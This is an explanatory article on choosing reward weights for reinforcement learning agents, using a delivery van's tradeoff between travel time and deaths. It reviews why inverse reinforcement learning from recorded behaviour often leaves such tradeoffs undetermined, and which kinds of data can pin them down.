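# Setting reward weights from expert estimates when behaviour does not reveal the tradeoffs

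## Reward weights and the tradeoffs they express

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The designer writes the formula that computes the reward from what happened. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state, to collect more total reward.

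A reward formula has to set how much of one outcome makes up for a given amount of another. A self-driving car can arrive sooner if it accepts more risk, and an insulin pump can save money on treatment if it accepts somewhat worse health for the patient. The formula's weights fix these tradeoffs, whether or not anyone chose them carefully. Designers often hope to infer the tradeoffs from recorded human behaviour, but behaviour does not always reveal them. One alternative is to use estimates that specialists such as actuaries, safety economists and health economists have already calculated for their own purposes.

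### Trajectories, features and return

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a task, such as one drive from a depot to a customer. What matters in a trajectory can usually be summarised by a few measured quantities, called outcome features, such as minutes taken, crashes and fuel burnt. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) give the example of an agent that sets lockdown rules in a pandemic. Its features might be the share of the population in a critical condition, the severity of the restrictions and the hospital capacity.

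The usual way to turn features into a reward is to take a linear combination, multiplying each feature by a fixed number, its reward weight, and adding up the results.

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Here φ₁ is the amount of the first feature that occurs in one step, w₁ is its weight, and d is the number of features. Outcomes to avoid have negative weights. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory. Because the formula is linear, one can just as well total each feature over the trajectory first and apply the weights at the end:

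return = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w_dΦ_d

where Φ₁ is the trajectory's total of the first feature. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work entirely in this second form and describe a trajectory only by its totals. If the features are minutes and crashes, two drives that each take 30 minutes without a crash have the same return, however different the streets.

The trajectory of a trip isn't known in advance, so the agent maximizes the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns with each counted in proportion to its probability. Linearity also helps here, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash enters the sum as 0.001 crashes.

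Many systems also discount, shrinking each reward according to how far in the future it lies, which can badly distort a tradeoff. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox works out the effect for a car that makes ten decisions a second and keeps 99% of a reward's value per step of delay. A reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth. A crash one minute ahead would count for very little against a small gain now, even with a heavy weight on crashes. For tasks with a definite end, such as a drive, Knox recommends no discounting in the definition of the task. Below, "return" always means the undiscounted sum of rewards.

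The choice of features already decides part of the tradeoff. A feature that the designer leaves out effectively has a weight of zero, so the agent may sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere. A designer who penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) also warn about features that describe a way of driving rather than its result. A penalty for changing lanes, which may seem sensible, would discourage a car from moving over to give room to an unpredictable pedestrian.

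Not every goal fits a weighted sum. Knox and colleagues consider progress towards the destination, measured as the share of the route the car has covered. One car always stops exactly halfway. Another completes half of its trips and does not start the rest. Both average one half, but the researchers would much prefer to commute in the second. Because the two cars have equal average progress, no weight on progress can separate them, and the reward needs a better feature. Knox's advice is still to begin with a linear reward and "stubbornly try to make it work".

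### Why only the ratios matter

If a designer doubles every weight, every return doubles, so the same trajectory still has the highest return and the same policy is still best. The same holds for any other positive multiplier. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this change positive linear scaling and proves that it preserves both the ranking of trajectories by return and the ranking of lotteries over trajectories, which are gambles that give each trajectory a stated probability.

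A single weight therefore has no meaning on its own. A weight of −50 on a crash can't be interpreted without knowing the weight on a minute or a safe arrival on the same scale. The tradeoff ratio, one reward weight divided by another, gives the amount of one outcome that offsets a unit of the other. A reward with d features has d − 1 independent ratios, so with two features there is only one number to find.

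Knox lists a published reward for a car that has to cross junctions with a blocked view. It subtracts 0.01 for every time step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the far side. One collision therefore counts as much as 1,000 time steps, and it cancels the reward for ten successful crossings. Whoever chose the weights may never have considered these ratios, but the weights still imply them.

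Other changes look equally harmless but can alter which behaviour the reward favours. One is adding a constant to the reward at every step. Knox points out that this is safe when all trajectories from a given state have the same length, which is usually not true of tasks with a goal. For example, if a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a target, the shortest route has the highest return. If 2 is added to the reward at every step, the robot gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the target. Another is clipping, by which some learning algorithms cut off large rewards at a fixed limit. In Knox's example, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 gives the two rewards equal magnitude, although the original ratio was a million to one.

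Some statistical models of human choice, however, assume that people make more mistakes when two options are close in return. Doubling the weights doubles the gaps between options, so such a model predicts fewer mistakes, and the frequency of mistakes therefore gives information about the overall size of the weights. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the assumed noise. In any case, changing the overall size of the weights changes how reliably the model predicts a person will choose, but leaves the tradeoff ratios the same.

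### The delivery van

For example, a delivery van can reach a customer by two roads, and the faster one adds a one-in-a-million risk of a death. The two outcome features are minutes and deaths, both of which are things to avoid.

Suppose a minute is worth 30 cents and preventing a statistical death is worth 12 million dollars. A statistical death is one expected death. For example, if a million vans each run an extra one-in-a-million risk of a death, one death is expected. Both dollar figures are round numbers chosen for easy division, though the second is close to official practice. Knox and colleagues report that the US Department of Transportation used 11.6 million dollars in 2020 as its value of a statistical life. That value is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death.

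The tradeoff ratio is 12,000,000 divided by 0.30, or 40 million minutes per death. That is about 76 years of driving time. The unit in which the designer writes the weights makes no difference to it:

| Unit of the reward | Weight on a minute | Weight on a death | Minutes per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | −0.30 | −12,000,000 | 40 million |
| Cents | −30 | −1,200,000,000 | 40 million |
| Minutes | −1 | −40,000,000 | 40 million |

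For any given trip, all three rows lead to the same choice of road. Money gives unlike outcomes a convenient common unit, which is why Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the reward for driving in currency. But the van's choice depends on the 40 million, the minutes the faster road saves and the risk it adds. Changing the unit won't correct the 40 million if it is wrong.

### Indifference points

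It is hard to judge whether a ratio like 40 million is reasonable, but expressing the same information as a gamble can make it easier. Knox illustrates this with three possible drives, whose order is uncontroversial: a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a crash returns −50.

Now let the car set off on a trip that has a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The expected return is

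0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4

which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. An agent with this reward will drive, although one trip in ten ends in a crash. The human stakeholder in Knox's example ranks that gamble below staying parked. So the reward puts the three outcomes in the right order and still gets the gamble wrong.

The indifference point marks where the ranking flips. It is the probability p at which a gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as a certain middle one:

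return(middle) = p × return(better) + (1 − p) × return(worse)

Solving for p gives

p = [return(middle) − return(worse)] / [return(better) − return(worse)]

In Knox's example, a successful trip earns 10, a crash earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected reward when the chance of success is (0 + 50) / (10 + 50) = 5/6. The agent does better to drive if the chance is higher and to stay parked if it is lower, so this reward favours driving even when almost one trip in six ends in a crash.

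The formula divides one difference between returns by another, so multiplying all the weights by the same number changes neither the indifference point nor the tradeoff ratio. Whenever the middle outcome has a return of zero, a ratio of r successes per crash gives an indifference point of r / (r + 1). Here the penalty for a crash is five times the reward for a success, so the indifference point is 5 / (5 + 1), or 5/6.

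A designer can work backwards from an acceptable crash rate to the penalty. If a successful trip returns 10 and a parked car returns 0, an indifference point of 99% requires a crash to return −990. Accepting no more than one crash in a million trips requires −9,999,990. A designer who intends that limit but picks −50 because it looks severe next to 10 has made the penalty too small by a factor of about 200,000.

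The three outcomes have the same order in every version: success, then parked, then crash. Ranking them therefore can't determine whether the crash should return −50 or −10 million. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that error-free comparisons between trajectories reveal only their order, which is not enough to find the best policy when chance affects the outcome. Preferences between gambles provide some of the missing information. They also allow rewards to be checked against recorded collision rates for human drivers, and Knox and colleagues used indifference points in this way to audit published driving rewards.

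### Where the weights could come from

Many designers set the weights by hand and adjust them until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly because researchers lack a principled way to weigh features that come in different units. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) had already given driving as an example of a task where it may be hard to specify exactly how the aims trade off. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction for general readers, asks them to imagine deciding precisely how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

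Two families of methods try to learn the weights from people instead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour by searching for weights that would have made that behaviour a good choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates this to the economists' notion of revealed preference, and notes that several reward functions can typically account for the same behaviour. Preference learning uses people's choices between pairs of trajectories or outcomes, and searches for weights that give the chosen item in each pair the higher return.

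That leaves three proposed sources for a number like the van's 40 million minutes per death. The first is behaviour, meaning records of which road drivers took and what they knew of the risk at the time. The second is an expert figure, a tradeoff ratio that specialists have calculated from data or elicited by a stated method. The third is people's comparisons, in which someone is given descriptions of two trips, one slower and one slightly more dangerous, and says which is better.

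## Why observed behaviour can leave a tradeoff open

Suppose a delivery firm has records of which of the two roads its drivers took, and a designer wants to use them to set the van's ratio of minutes to deaths. The program that infers the weights, called the learner below, relies on assumptions about which roads each driver could choose from, what the driver believed about the risk and how well the driver chose. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, but even if they all hold, a single choice only puts a limit on the ratio.

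### Each choice sets a limit

Consider a driver who accepts the one-in-a-million added risk of a death to save 60 minutes. Call the tradeoff ratio r, in minutes per death. If the driver chose well by their own standards, the 60 minutes were worth at least as much to them as a millionth of a death:

60 ≥ r × 0.000001, so r ≤ 60 million

Now the van has to plan a trip on which the same added risk saves only 10 minutes. The fast road is better if r is below 10 million and worse if r is above it. The driver's choice fits ratios of both 5 million and 40 million, so it doesn't settle which road the van should take. If another driver turned down the same risk when it would save 10 minutes, that driver's ratio would be at least 10 million. If both drivers share the same ratio, it is between 10 and 60 million.

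The same reasoning works with any number of features. Write w for the weight vector, which is the list of all the reward weights. Choosing one trajectory over another then implies

w · (Φ_chosen − Φ_rejected) ≥ 0

where the dot stands for the same weighted sum as in the return, here taken over the differences in feature totals. The weight vectors that make the two trajectories exactly equal form a flat surface through zero, and the choice rules out everything on one side of it. What remains is a half-space. After many choices, the learner is left with the weight vectors that lie in all of the half-spaces at once, and these make up the feasible set.

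Even a person's entire policy gives only inequalities on the weights. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates a theorem, published by Ng and Russell in 2000, that a policy is optimal exactly when the weights satisfy one such inequality for every state and every action the person could have taken instead. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example in which a robot delivering a package takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. An observer can conclude that crossing the mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps, but can't put an upper limit on how bad it is.

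*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops each reduce to linear inequalities on the weights if the person makes no mistakes. A demonstration supplies many inequalities at once, because the person preferred it to every alternative. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set of weights.

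Reporting only a learner's average estimate of the reward weights can hide how uncertain that estimate is. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) notes that after a single well-placed inequality, the average of the remaining weight vectors can point in exactly the right direction while the uncertainty around it is still large.

Economists have run into the same limitation when studying real decisions about speed and death. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) studied the effects of a 1987 change that let US states raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Speeds rose by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In the 21 states that raised the limit and had complete data, people saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. The economists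 reasoned that these states must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, so 125,000 hours is an upper limit on the value they placed on one life. At the average hourly wage, this equals $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

In the van's units, 125,000 hours is 7.5 million minutes per death, so if the states knew what they were choosing, their ratio was far below 40 million. Their choice doesn't show how far below 7.5 million it was. To estimate the value itself, Ashenfelter and Greenstone needed a further model of why some states were more likely than others to raise the limit. The estimates were generally below $1.54 million, but "very imprecise".

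### Records that rule nothing out

Some choices don't usefully limit the ratio between two reward weights. If a driver takes a road that is both faster and safer than the alternatives, that choice is optimal under every reward that penalises travel time and deaths, whatever the ratio of their weights. The learner is left with whatever it assumed about the weights beforehand.

A choice can also be uninformative because of what the learner already knows. Once a driver has accepted the risk to save 60 minutes, a record of the same driver accepting it to save 90 adds nothing, since r ≤ 60 million already implies r ≤ 90 million. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues account for this when choosing which pairs of trajectories to ask about. For each pair, they compute the smallest and largest difference in return that any feasible weight vector allows. If the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000,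 the weights are still very uncertain, but every feasible weight vector gives the same trajectory the higher return, so they give the pair a score of zero and ask about another.

A different problem arises when two features always move together. Suppose every recorded trip burns a litre of fuel per ten minutes. A trip's time and fuel then contribute

(weight on a minute + 0.1 × weight on a litre) × minutes

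to the return. The learner can put the whole cost on minutes, the whole cost on fuel, or any mixture with the same total, and its predictions for these trips will be identical. The difference matters once the firm buys an electric van. A reward that put the whole cost on fuel gives that van no reason to hurry, so it should accept no added risk to save any number of minutes.

The tradeoff between minutes and deaths is hard to infer mainly because deaths are rare. In 10,000 trips on the fast road, the added risk leads to 0.01 expected deaths, and there is a 99% chance that it causes none. The records will probably show no deaths on either road. If they contain outcomes but no estimates of risk, the difference in deaths between the roads is zero. Multiplying zero by any weight gives zero, so a weight of −40 million on a death fits these records exactly as well as a weight of −40.

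The learner can also make the opposite mistake if one of the trips ends in a death and it treats the recorded outcome as what the driver chose. It will then infer that the driver gave up a life to save 60 minutes, so r is at most 60. The driver actually accepted a one-in-a-million chance of a death. To estimate r sensibly, the learner needs that probability as a feature, probably from accident statistics collected elsewhere.

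### When people misjudge the risk or plan badly

The limit of 60 million assumed that the driver knew the risk. Suppose the driver instead believed the risk was one in ten million. Accepting it to save 60 minutes then shows only that r is at most 600 million. A driver whose true r is 300 million would take the fast road on this belief, and a learner that uses the true risk would wrongly infer that r is below 60 million. The choice depends on r multiplied by the risk the driver had in mind, so someone who cares little about death and someone who underestimates the danger can behave in the same way.

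The speed limit study depends on the same assumption. If a state expected only a tenth of the extra deaths, it thought it was saving 1.25 million hours for each life lost. The upper bound is then 75 million minutes per death, which no longer rules out 40 million.

False beliefs are one of several ways in which behaviour can mislead. In a 2017 post on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk. Many methods allow for occasional random mistakes, but people's errors are often systematic. The post simulates one such case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about and leaves it until the last. One model assumes that she plans optimally apart from random noise. After six days of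 waiting, it assigns a probability close to 1 to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she does finish, it attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its initial estimate. A second model allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

The second model does better because someone included procrastination in it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner can't infer both how a person plans and what they prefer from behaviour alone.

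They represent a person as a pair: a reward function R for what the person wants, and a planner p that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So a driver who takes the fast road might be weighing minutes against deaths competently, or might want to lose as much time as possible and be very bad at choosing roads that do so.

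An agent acting on the inferred reward could do very badly. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the agent adopts, behaviour alone can't rule out a reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

An obvious reply is that these explanations are absurd, and that a learner should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three silly pairs come close to that minimum:

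- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does.

Preferring simpler explanations also does not distinguish a sensible reward from its exact opposite. If a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, then so does the reward -R with a planner that reverses the sign before applying p, which takes very little extra code. This second pair describes a person who wants what they seem to avoid and always fails to get it.

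Not all of the argument is proven. The results about simplicity require a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible pair could have the shortest code of all. The paper only conjectures that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones. It supports this by noting how much detail an account of human bias would need, such as why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. It also cites evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

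The theorem holds even for an observer who has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state, so further watching would not help. But it applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan. If the observer assumes that the driver knew the risk and chose competently, the limit of 60 million follows as before. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and stress that observation can't supply them. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's premise that the states must have valued the hours more than the lives is one example. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" in the result, because people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, presumably by sharing assumptions of this kind.

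### When the learner is wrong about the options

Even a competent driver with accurate beliefs can mislead a learner that is wrong about which options the driver had. If the slower road was closed that day, the driver's choice of the faster one gives no information about r, but a learner that assumes both roads were open will still conclude that r ≤ 60 million.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice, though a cheaper and larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

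Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by whether the best option was available to the person, and by whether the robot's assumed set of options is smaller than, larger than, or partly different from the real one. They tested the five possible combinations in four simulated grids, where a robot had to reach a goal and could cross lava on the way. The robot knew the weight on the goal but had to infer the weights on lava and on each step taken. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using the wrong set. They then measured how much less return the robot earned, under the true reward, than a robot that knew the right set.

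The median loss was zero in every class, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its behaviour, but the mean loss varied widely. When the best option was missing from the person's set and the two sets only partly overlapped, the mean loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In the two most similar classes, the mean losses were 0.23 and about zero, and no loss exceeded 1.7. The worst cases occurred when the person's best available path was the worst path in the robot's assumed set. In one, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's assumed set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred longer paths with more lava.

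Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors about which options a person had cancel out on average. If the person would pick the same path from the real and assumed sets of options, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. A designer who has made one such error with one data set can still incur a loss.

They tentatively advise assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst class less likely. But this doesn't always work, and the robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed too many options. In another of their simulations, the robot learned a poor reward when it assumed a wider choice than the person, who considered only paths that ended at the goal. In most of the experiments, they drew the sets at random in small artificial worlds, so the figures don't show how often real records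 contain each kind of error.

### When the person saw something that nobody recorded

A learner can also have the right options and still lack information that the person used. Suppose the fast road always saves 60 minutes, and the driver takes it on dry days, when the risk is the usual one in a million, but refuses it when ice raises the risk to one in 100,000. The driver's choices then imply that r is at most 60 million and at least 6 million. If nobody recorded the ice, the learner applies the dry-day risk to every trip and reads each refusal as r ≥ 60 million. Only r = 60 million satisfies both limits, so the learner infers an exact value that the driver's choices don't support.

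In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data set omits blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. But the data are equally consistent with every decision being right, and the researchers choose to trust the doctors.

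They then ask how much unrecorded information it would take to make the recorded actions look optimal. They first fit one reward function to all the trajectories in the usual way. Then they hold that function fixed and search for adjustments to the reward, separate for each trajectory, that account for the actions it doesn't explain. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, and their average size measures how much information may be missing.

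The researchers first tested the measure in simulated navigation tasks, where they knew what they had hidden. It increased, as it should, when they hid more: the average size was 1.2 with a single left-or-right instruction hidden and 2.7 with two independent ones hidden. They next removed features from a cancer treatment simulator and from real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The accuracy figures are the share of the expert's actions that each method matched.

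| Setting | What the learner could see | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All features but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
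| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The higher accuracy alone is weak evidence, because adjustments made separately for each trajectory could in principle encode every action the expert took. The size of the adjustments is more informative, because it grows as the researchers hide useful features and, in the intensive-care data, hardly changes when the learner is given features that predict little.

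Even with every recorded feature, the standard method matched only 63% of the clinicians' actions. Benac and colleagues suggest that bedside assessments and other unrecorded context may explain some of the gap. But nobody knows how much information is actually missing from these records, and the measure assumes that the clinicians acted almost optimally, so it would count any real mistakes as missing information too. The measure is useful as a warning that a data set may be a poor source of tradeoffs, but it doesn't correct the weights, because it leaves the shared reward function as the standard method estimated it.

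### Which gaps more data would close

More records of the same kind reduce the effects of chance. If a driver sometimes takes the wrong turning, a long record will show which road they usually prefer. Enough trips would also reveal the risk of death, although ten million trips on the fast road would produce only ten extra deaths on average.

Repeated observations of the same choice don't narrow the range of possible tradeoffs, so a million drivers who accept the same risk for the same 60 minutes provide only one distinct inequality. Choices with different stakes do narrow it. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) contains a proof that random half-space cuts shrink the remaining ambiguity exponentially. But the cuts have to fall in different directions, and the environment may not allow that. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited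 feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so the learner may need to see the person act in another. Collecting varied behaviour can also be dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a useful set of trajectories has to include sufficiently bad ones, which is often unacceptable outside a simulator.

When the learner's model is wrong about drivers' beliefs, options or circumstances, more of the same data can make matters worse. If a thousand drivers share a false belief about the risk and the model doesn't account for it, their choices will make the learner more confident in the wrong ratio. A different kind of record would help, such as the risk figure the driver saw, the routes the navigation system offered or the state of the road. With all of these, the learner would still need an assumption about how people plan.

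Testing the learned reward on new choices may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. Similarly, if only one trip in a hundred involves a real choice between time and safety, a learner can get the weight on a death completely wrong and still predict almost every trip.

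## Taking the weights from more informative behaviour

Driving records that fit both 5 million and 40 million minutes per death may lack the choices that would distinguish between the two values. A designer can look for such choices before turning to an outside number. Behaviour has an advantage because the drivers themselves gave up the minutes or accepted the risk, on the roads where the van will drive. An economist's figure for a road-building programme describes other people in another situation. Several mathematical results show which choices would determine a tradeoff and how many of them a learner needs.

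### Counting how often people choose each option

The inequalities so far used only which road a driver took. If a driver varies, the share of trips on each road carries more information. A common way to use it is to assume entropy regularisation, which means that the person maximises the return plus a bonus for varying their actions. The bonus is a number λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy in state s then gives action a the probability

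π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

where Q(s,a) is the total the person can expect after taking that action, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a higher one. As λ shrinks towards zero, the person always picks the best.

With two roads, the formula reduces to

gap in return = λ × log(odds of taking the fast road)

where log is the natural logarithm. Take a driver who faces an added risk of one in a million on the fast road. Measured in minutes, the fast road is better by the minutes it saves minus r/1,000,000. Suppose the driver takes it on 88% of trips when it saves 60 minutes and on 73% when it saves 50. The logs of the odds are about 2 and 1, so

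60 − r/1,000,000 = 2λ

50 − r/1,000,000 = λ

Subtracting one equation from the other gives λ = 10, and r is then 40 million. The two frequencies determine a ratio that the inequalities could only bound. This result depends on a precise assumption about how people vary, and a different assumption would give a different ratio.

### Separating present rewards from future ones

Each of those choices ends with the trip. In most tasks, an action also affects what the person can do later. A driver who stops at a service station may enjoy the coffee, or may want to be alert for the next three hours. How often the driver stops reveals only the combined value of the enjoyment and the alertness.

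Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much this leaves open. They assume that the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, along with λ, the effects of every action and the discount factor γ, which is the share of a reward's value that survives each step of delay. Their first theorem lets the learner pick any number v(s) for each state. The reward function

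R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

then produces exactly the observed policy, and v(s) turns out to be the total the person can expect from state s onwards. An environment with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 unknown rewards. Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the policy supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 40 in all. Ten remain free.

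Cao and colleagues propose observing behaviour under the same reward function in a second setting, with another discount factor or with actions that lead to different places. A driver who hardly cares about the next few hours and still stops must like the coffee, while someone who stops only before a long drive does it to stay alert. The second policy provides another 40 numbers without adding any unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two settings are "value-distinguishing", either no reward function fits both policies or the policies determine it up to an added constant. Roughly, settings are value-distinguishing when no change in the state values, apart from a constant shift, could alter the inferred reward in the same way in both.

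They tested this on a randomly generated environment of the same size. Given only a policy optimal for γ = 0.95, the learner reproduced the policy almost perfectly from six different starting points but inferred the wrong rewards. When it was also given a policy optimal for γ = 0.25, it recovered the rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. As the end of a shift approaches, the driver's reward function stays the same but less time remains, so comparing early and late choices helps to separate the reward from the value of the future. Cao and colleagues show that one such policy is enough if the learner knows the reward at the end and the person's actions lead to sufficiently varied states. This result also holds without discounting.

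The leftover constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but in a trip that ends, adding a constant to every minute has the same effect as changing the weight on a minute, so it alters r. The designer has to remove the constant by fixing the reward in some state, for example by setting it to zero once the van has arrived.

Real records fall well short of what the theorem assumes, which is that two groups of drivers have identical rewards but differ in patience or surroundings, and that their policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Extreme choices are also a problem, because people take the worse option too rarely for anyone to measure how often. With λ = 10 and r = 40 million, the model gives an action that is certain to kill a probability of about e to the power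 of −4 million. The useful data therefore have to come from choices between options that people find close in value.

### Learning from close calls

That conclusion also follows from inverse decision theory, which studies people's choices between two actions on incomplete evidence to infer how they weigh the two mistakes they could make. The theory's statistics come from *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021), whose running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

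Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat one who is. Laidlaw and Russell show that any set of losses for the four possible results reduces to this single number, provided that the right decision is always better than the wrong one. If the probability of a heart attack given the evidence is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating. Treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. So a doctor who treats once the probability reaches 20% considers a missed heart attack as bad as four needless treatments.

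If every patient obviously is or isn't having a heart attack, all competent doctors make the same decisions, and those decisions are consistent with almost any c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that however much of this data a learner has, and whatever method it uses, there is some c for which its estimate is off by at least a fixed margin at least half the time. Decisions about patients whose probability of a heart attack is near the doctor's threshold are much more informative.

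The number of decisions needed follows from a short argument. Suppose a share b of cases have a q at most ε above c, and another share b have a q at most ε below it. The estimate will be within ε of the truth if the record includes at least one case from each band. The chance that m independent cases all miss a particular band is (1 − b)^m, which is at most e^(−bm), so the chance of missing either is at most 2e^(−bm). To keep that below δ, the learner needs

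m ≥ log(2/δ) / b

Laidlaw and Russell write b as p_c ε, where p_c is roughly the density of cases around the threshold.

The same formula applies to the van. Taking the slow road when the fast one would have been safe wastes 60 minutes, and a death on the fast road counts as r lost minutes. The threshold is c = 60/r, or 1.5 in a million if r is 40 million. Suppose the learner wants to estimate c to within 10%, which puts r between about 36 and 44 million, and accepts a 5% chance of failure. If 1% of trips fall in each band, log(40)/0.01 gives 369 trips. A lower bound in the same paper implies that no method can guarantee this accuracy in every such problem with fewer than about 29 trips.

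The strongest point in favour of behavioural evidence is that the rarity of deaths no longer matters once the learner has a risk estimate for every trip, so none of the 369 trips has to end in a death. Someone still has to supply those estimates, but they concern facts about roads, and the learner infers the values from the drivers' choices.

If the doctor considers only some of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and the learner knows this, the same bound applies with q replaced by the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements. If the learner has to work out which evidence the doctor used, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs a further technical condition. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't apply here because of these assumptions about how people err.

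They don't cover every error, because Laidlaw and Russell still assume the person picks the best of the rules they consider, judged by the true probabilities. That assumption can hold for a doctor who overlooks a test result, but not for a driver with false beliefs about the risk.

### Drivers who overweight the worst case

Inverse decision theory also assumes that people weigh each outcome by its probability. They often don't, which can distort the inferred weights. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) compared two models of ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead made one of four manoeuvres at random, with probabilities that the participants did not know. The researchers fitted both models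 to one minute of driving and used them to predict another minute.

In the risk-neutral model, the driver minimises the expected cost under the true probabilities. In the risk-sensitive model, the driver considers a set of probability distributions and minimises the highest expected cost under any of them. The two models coincide if the set contains only the true distribution, and the driver always plans for the worst case if it contains every possible distribution. The learner infers this set together with the weights.

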